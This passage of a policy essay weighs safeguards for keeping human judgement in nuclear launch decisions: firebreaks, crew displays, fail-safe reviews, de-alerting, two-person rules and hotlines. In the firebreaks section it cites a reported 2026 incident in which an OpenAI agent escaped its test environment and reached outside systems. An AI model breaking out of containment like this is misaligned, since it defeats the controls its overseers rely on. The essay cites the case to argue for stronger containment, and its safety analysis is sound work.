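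McGuire's story is better evidence that a norm can take hold without verification. In 2021 Pentagon staff could not see why anyone would make the pledge. Within five years Congress had written a version of it into law, China had accepted part of it, and an American administration hostile to UN rules on AI had renewed it. An official who wanted to automate a launch decision would now have to argue against declared policy. That would not stop a determined president, but it could stop a proposal that would otherwise get through the bureaucracy because nobody had a reason to object.

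None of this proves that the promises have changed what any military does. American officers opposed uncrewed nuclear bombers before 2022, and leaders generally dislike giving up control of nuclear weapons, so governments may have promised only what they already meant to do. Stronger evidence would be a military giving up an advantage to keep a promise, for example an air force turning down a faster warning system because its crews could not check the results.

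Promises may also be easier to enforce at home than abroad. Congress can ask the Pentagon which actions it considers "critical to informing" the president and who performs them, but it cannot inspect a Chinese command centre. The Pentagon needs staff responsible for knowing the answers, but in early 2026 most posts in its office for overseeing the responsible use of AI were empty.

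## Measures that could preserve human judgement

A promise of human control does not specify what the person in control must be able to see, how long they have to decide, or who may contradict them. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements between states must turn this broad principle into operational safeguards. The proposed safeguards address different failures. For example, a ban on automated launch prevents formal delegation of the launch decision, but it does not help a president who has seven minutes to decide and only one source of information.

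### Whether a human in the loop is enough

Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, points out that a command chain could be fully automated from the satellite data to the final recommendation and still have a human in the loop. Lin prefers the phrase "meaningful human control" because, even without a firm definition, it makes people ask what the human is supposed to do.

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, think that such pledges create an "illusion of safety". They propose adding a numerical limit on risk, an idea from nuclear power. In 1986 the American nuclear regulator set a goal of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. States could similarly agree to keep the risk of an accidental nuclear launch below, for instance, 1 in 10 million per year, and each could choose its own mix of people and software to meet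 that limit.

Engineers would estimate the risk with an event tree, which follows a fault through each safeguard that might stop it. Suppose software reports a non-existent attack twice a year. Other systems fail to correct 1 percent of these reports, operators checking the source data miss 1 percent of the uncorrected ones, and leaders act on 1 percent of those that reach them. The risk of an accidental launch is then 2 in a million per year, or 20 times the proposed limit. If operators instead miss half of the reports that the other systems fail to correct, the risk rises to 1 in 10,000 per year, or 1,000 times the limit.

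A state could not prove from its operating record that it met the limit, because 95 percent confidence would require about 30 million years without an accidental launch. Saltini and Pan accept that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, but think trying would be worthwhile because it would show how little the simpler pledges guarantee. The method seems useful within one government, where engineers could compare designs and find the weakest safeguard. It is a poor basis for a treaty, because each state would choose its own inputs and its rivals could not check them.

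People also make bad judgements without AI. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, in which people who opposed nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as the projected number of American military deaths rose. Slovic and Lin worry that AI will amplify such blind spots. A person in the loop may therefore protect well against a false alarm but less well against a deliberate decision to strike in a war that is going badly.

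### Keeping AI out of some tasks

Few people object to barring AI from launching nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* calls automated retaliation highly risky and recommends avoiding it. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests extending the Biden-Xi statement to all nuclear-armed states, or having their leaders make separate declarations if they cannot agree on a joint one.

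The main objection is that a first strike might kill a state's leaders before they could respond, as Lowther and McGiffin fear. Without automation, a state with no submarines at sea might have to authorise officers in advance to retaliate, and an officer could misuse that authority.

A technical barrier is harder to ignore than a declaration. The Arms Control Association proposes talks on automated "firebreaks" in command systems, which would block AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) calls for several layers of these, so that AI tools cannot reach data or functions outside their assigned role. It cites an OpenAI agent that escaped from a test environment in 2026 and got into outside systems. The incident is a good reason not to rely on a developer's assurances about how a model will behave, though it does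 not show that an AI model could break into a nuclear command system. The simplest firebreak is to have no connection between the model and the launch network. This costs little if engineers plan for it before they build the new command systems, but much more if they have to separate the two later.

A ban on delegating nuclear launch decisions to AI would probably change little in the near term, since AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* predicts that no government will do this. Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, is more concerned that AI will speed up decisions and shape "what commanders believe to be true".

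**Nuclear recommendations.** A stricter limit would stop AI from recommending nuclear options. *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026), a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues against going that far. Peters would give AI no authority over launches, courses of action or targets, but he wants planners to use it to estimate how an enemy would react.

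In Peters's example, the United States destroys a Chinese naval base on Hainan with conventional weapons. A model might predict a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, a 20 percent chance of no response, a 10 percent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 percent chance of one on Hawaii. After a Chinese nuclear attack, commanders could also ask the model which American response was most likely to end the war. Peters argues that if AI can predict such reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it.

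Nobody can test whether an AI model accurately predicts the chance that a strike will have a particular result. Researchers would need dozens of comparable strikes to tell whether a predicted 10 percent chance is really 20 percent, and there have been none. Exact figures could also give a president false confidence, because a model may answer the same question differently each time, as Jensen and colleagues found.

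Neither AI models nor human experts have a record of nuclear wars to learn from, but a model could still be useful by suggesting a reaction that planners had missed. This is a good argument for using AI in peacetime planning, when people have weeks to challenge its suggestions, but it is less convincing during a crisis. A ban on AI recommendations that applied only in a crisis would preserve most of the benefit, though presidents would have to wait longer for new options, including smaller ones. Officials would also have to decide whether a ranked list of options counts as a recommendation.

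Lin thinks that an AI system combining all the warning sensors would almost certainly have mistaken the false alarm of November 1979 for a real attack, so somebody has to look beyond the sensor data. Under a ban on such systems, software could still process each sensor's signals, but people would decide whether an attack was under way. They would take longer and might miss some attacks that a good model would have caught. China's engineers, who seem to worry more about missed attacks than about false alarms, would probably object.

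Lin offers six conditions that make a use of AI less risky. Applied to three possible uses, they give roughly these results:

| Condition | Predicting when parts will fail | Planning strikes in peacetime | Judging an attack under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes do little harm | Usually | No | No |
| Companies do something similar | Yes | Partly | No |
| People have time to review the output | Yes | Yes | No |
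| People can check the output against facts | Yes | Partly | No |
| The system works without the AI | Yes | Yes | Only if crews keep their old tools |
| Something else can limit the damage | Yes | Yes | Partly |

Lin advises against weighting the conditions equally, but considers a use more sensible if it meets more of them. This is a practical way to sort proposals, although failing one condition badly could outweigh meeting five others.

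He also thinks AI could strengthen human control. The Pentagon continuously checks people who work with nuclear weapons for signs of unreliability, such as debt, drug use or misconduct. AI could flag cases for human reviewers and recognise the people allowed into a secure area, for instance by the way they walk. But an autocrat could use similar software to remove officers likely to question an order, which would weaken one of the safeguards that human control is supposed to provide.

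### Helping crews to judge

Independent sensors are the best-tested safeguard, since they exposed the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980. They protect against AI errors only if crews can see each sensor's result separately and the sensors do not share a flaw. A second kind of sensor is expensive, and waiting for it uses up some of the few minutes the president has to decide.

A display could also show how uncertain the software's assessments are. The European Leadership Network argues that decision-makers must at least know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence level, and have the authority and time to disregard it. A confidence level can mislead because, as Chatham House points out, peacetime data differ from crisis data. A model that was right 97 percent of the time in peacetime may still report 97 percent confidence when its input is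 entirely new. The display should therefore warn the crew when incoming data look unlike anything in the model's training data.

Another safeguard is to have crews record their own assessment before they see the machine's. The software could run at the same time, so this need not add much delay. If the assessments differed, the crew would send both up the chain of command, along with the sensor readings. Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment also answered before they got advice, but no group saw the advice first, so the experiment cannot show how much the order matters. The records would at least let investigators see how often crews deferred to the machine and whether they were right to.

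Pogrebna and Paul (2026), in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, describe a workshop in which groups played through the same nuclear crisis three times. The first round had no disruptive technology. The second added deepfakes, AI-generated misinformation and cyberattacks. The third kept these threats and added an AI tool that warned players where bias might enter their decisions but did not recommend any action.

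Workshop participants tended to trust AI when it supported what they already thought and to dismiss it when it didn't. Pogrebna and Paul conclude that AI can reinforce overconfidence but can also expose hidden assumptions. It is unclear from the workshop whether the warnings helped, because every group received them in the third round, after two rounds of practice. Testing their effect would have required half the groups to play that round without warnings. Still, the participants' selective trust is a good reason to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice.

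Crews also need practice with software that fails. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* recommends testing AI with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulating attacks on both the software and its users. Tao's experiment supports showing crews a mistake by the software, but they should practise with correct warnings too. Crews should train on separate equipment, so that a simulated attack cannot appear on live displays as one did in November 1979. Shanahan considers exercises crucial but insufficient, because no simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis.

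### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic check on whether a state's nuclear systems are protected against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that AI may invalidate three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can adequately test the technology.

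The European Leadership Network wants the reviews to examine whether anyone could corrupt the data or the AI's output, whether responsibility is clear, and whether people can still interrupt an automated process. Reviewers could also time a warning crew, look at its screens and secretly plant a wrong answer in its software during an exercise. A state might give its own reviewers this access, though it would never give it to a foreign inspector, so the reviews are one of the few tools that could detect de facto delegation.

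The reviews need people who understand both advanced AI and nuclear operations, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative says that few nuclear operators or AI developers do. Commanders may also resist showing outsiders their most secret systems. A review could become outdated as soon as a contractor updated the model, so major updates should trigger a new review.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that several American agencies write a common method for assessing AI risks. It also proposes adding the Pentagon's AI office and its advanced research agency, DARPA, to the council that oversees nuclear modernisation. These measures would cost very little compared with the modernisation itself, which the Federation puts at $1.7 trillion or more over 30 years. The Arms Control Association goes further. It wants military officials in every nuclear-armed state to report regularly on their use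 of AI, with independent audits. Secret audits would be more realistic than public ones, since a published list of weaknesses would help an attacker.

Most of these ideas have had little testing. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes earlier recommendations as "tentative and scattershot". It is part of a joint project with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab to draw up a list of specific measures. The partners plan to try these in tabletop exercises set in the United States, then ask experts whether they would suit other nuclear states. The second step matters because a safeguard designed for a president with sole authority may not work for a committee in Beijing.

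### More time before a decision

Even a well-trained crew with excellent displays cannot give a president more than a few minutes to decide if the president has to launch before incoming missiles land. A government could plan to retaliate only after nuclear weapons have exploded on its territory, instead of relying on launch on warning. A false alarm would then not lead to a launch, whether a person or a machine had caused it. The Arms Control Association recommends moving away from prompt retaliation and declaring that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack.

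If the United States waits to launch, a real attack might destroy its silo missiles. Defenders of prompt launch would add that an enemy who expects the United States to wait has more reason to try a first strike. That argument is stronger for a state with most of its weapons in silos than for one with many submarines at sea.

A policy of waiting would matter most during a crisis, but a president could also abandon it then. Lin points out that a state could remove the pressure to launch quickly by giving up its silo missiles, though he takes no position on whether it should. Giving up the missiles would be much harder to reverse than a policy of waiting, but an enemy would then have fewer targets and could concentrate its weapons on submarine bases and bomber airfields.

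Lowering alert levels, or de-alerting, adds a physical delay before launch, for example by storing warheads away from their missiles. If putting them back takes six hours, a radar error that crews recognise within 20 minutes cannot lead to the launch of those missiles. The danger comes later in a crisis, when one side starts to put its warheads back and the other has to decide whether this is a precaution or preparation for an attack. De-alerting is therefore safest when both sides have other forces that would survive an attack, so that neither needs to rearm first.

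Submarines, mobile missiles and protected command posts reduce the pressure to act quickly. If Horowitz is right about second-strike confidence, they also give leaders less reason to automate. They are the most expensive option, and advocates of disarmament may object to building new weapons in the name of safety. AI could also help an enemy track submarines and mobile missiles, and Lin thinks states are very unlikely to agree to give up such tracking, because they could not verify compliance. Command posts need protection as much as the missiles do, since fear of losing the leadership led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter.

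### A second official's consent

In 2025 a group of Nobel laureates called for a "two-person rule" for any decision to use nuclear force. Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes their declaration, which also asks for more time to check information. The rule would protect against a leader who is confused, reckless or too trusting of a machine. In the cyber game run by Schneider and colleagues, a cabinet stopped a head of government who wanted to use nuclear weapons. Arkhipov may have played a similar part on B-59, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

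Suppose a launch requires approval from two officials, each of whom would approve it in 10 percent of false alarms and 95 percent of real attacks. If they judge independently, both would approve in only 1 percent of false alarms and about 90 percent of real attacks. Compared with leaving the decision to one official, requiring both would prevent nine out of ten mistaken launches but roughly double the chance of not retaliating against a real attack, from 5 to 10 percent. If both officials relied on the same AI-drafted briefing, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and the requirement would prevent far fewer mistaken launches.

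Participants in Pogrebna and Paul's workshop noted that hierarchy can silence dissent, which is a particular danger if the president can dismiss the second official. That official should therefore receive the evidence separately and give an opinion before hearing the president's.

People who want fast, certain retaliation can fairly object that an enemy could prevent it by killing or isolating just one of the two officials whose consent is required. Some American advisers already fail to join the launch conference in time. A narrower rule could require a second person's consent only if no nuclear weapon had yet exploded on the country's territory. It would cover first use and launch on warning, where a mistake could start a nuclear war, but leave retaliation after an attack to the president or a successor.

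### Agreements between rivals

Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that cooperation may be easier on AI and nuclear weapons than on other nuclear issues. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that year's NPT conference ended without agreement.

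The Rome Declaration, issued in July 2026 by a group that included Nobel laureates, went further and called for a treaty banning the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems. Lin's doubts about verification are a strong argument against such a treaty. He concludes that states should concentrate on restraining their own use of AI rather than rely on mutual promises to give up AI capabilities.

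His objection matters much less for hotlines and notifications, because a state doesn't have to inspect a rival's software to use them. The European Leadership Network recommends testing hotlines regularly, creating them where none exist and adding procedures for AI accidents and cyberattacks. If an autonomous drone crossed a border because of a software fault, its owner could report the fault before the other side responded. No model did this after an accident in Payne's games.

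A leader might not believe a hotline call saying that a drone attack was an accident, since a state that attacked deliberately could say the same. The caller could make the claim more credible by doing something visible, such as grounding its other drones. Governments may also be reluctant to admit that their weapons have failed. Even so, a hotline costs little, and a state can ignore a message it doesn't trust. A hotline is likely to help more in a slowly worsening war than in the few minutes after a missile warning.

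States could also announce exercises that involve autonomous systems. The European Leadership Network takes the Vienna Document as a model. This European agreement from the end of the Cold War requires states to exchange military information, announce major military activities and consult when tensions rise. The information also has to reach the people who need it, which Norway's notice of a rocket launch in 1995 and the American submarine signalling procedure in 1962 apparently did not. An agreement should include drills that test whether a notice reaches a warning crew or a ship.

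Shared definitions would make the existing promises easier to interpret. China and the United States could start by listing the tasks that each considers part of nuclear command, without revealing how they carry them out. Because Russia has objected to undefined terms, it might find talks about definitions harder to refuse. However, a long argument over definitions could also take the place of any other action.

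### Which failures each measure addresses

Measures that give leaders more time help with all three problems, but they require the largest changes to nuclear forces and plans. Most of the measures that require smaller changes address only one or two of the problems.

| Measure | Formal delegation | De facto delegation | Lack of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI launch authority, backed by firebreaks | Prevents it | Little effect | No effect |
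| No AI recommendations of nuclear options in a crisis | Little effect | Reduces it | May slow new options |
| People judge whether an attack is under way | Blocks automatic launch on warning | Reduces it | May slow the assessment |
| Independent sensors on separate displays | No effect | Reduces it | Waiting for confirmation uses up time |
| Displays that show uncertainty | No effect | Reduces it if crews understand them | Little effect |
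| Human assessment before the machine's | No effect | Probably reduces it | Small delay |
| Training with faulty software | No effect | Probably reduces it | Little effect |
| Fail-safe reviews | Can detect it | Can detect it | Can measure the time available |
| No reliance on launch on warning | Weakens the motive | Gives people time to check | Removes the main deadline |
| Lower alert levels | Weakens the motive if both sides comply | Gives people time to check | Adds hours or days, unless a race to rearm begins |
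| Survivable forces and command posts | Weaken the motive | Give people time to check | Reduce the pressure to launch early |
| Second official's consent | Prevents it where the rule applies | Helps if the official judges independently | Uses up time |
| Hotlines and notification of accidents | No effect | Provide information from outside the machine | Help mainly in slower crises |
| Shared definitions | Make a ban clearer | Help if they cover warning and advice | No effect |
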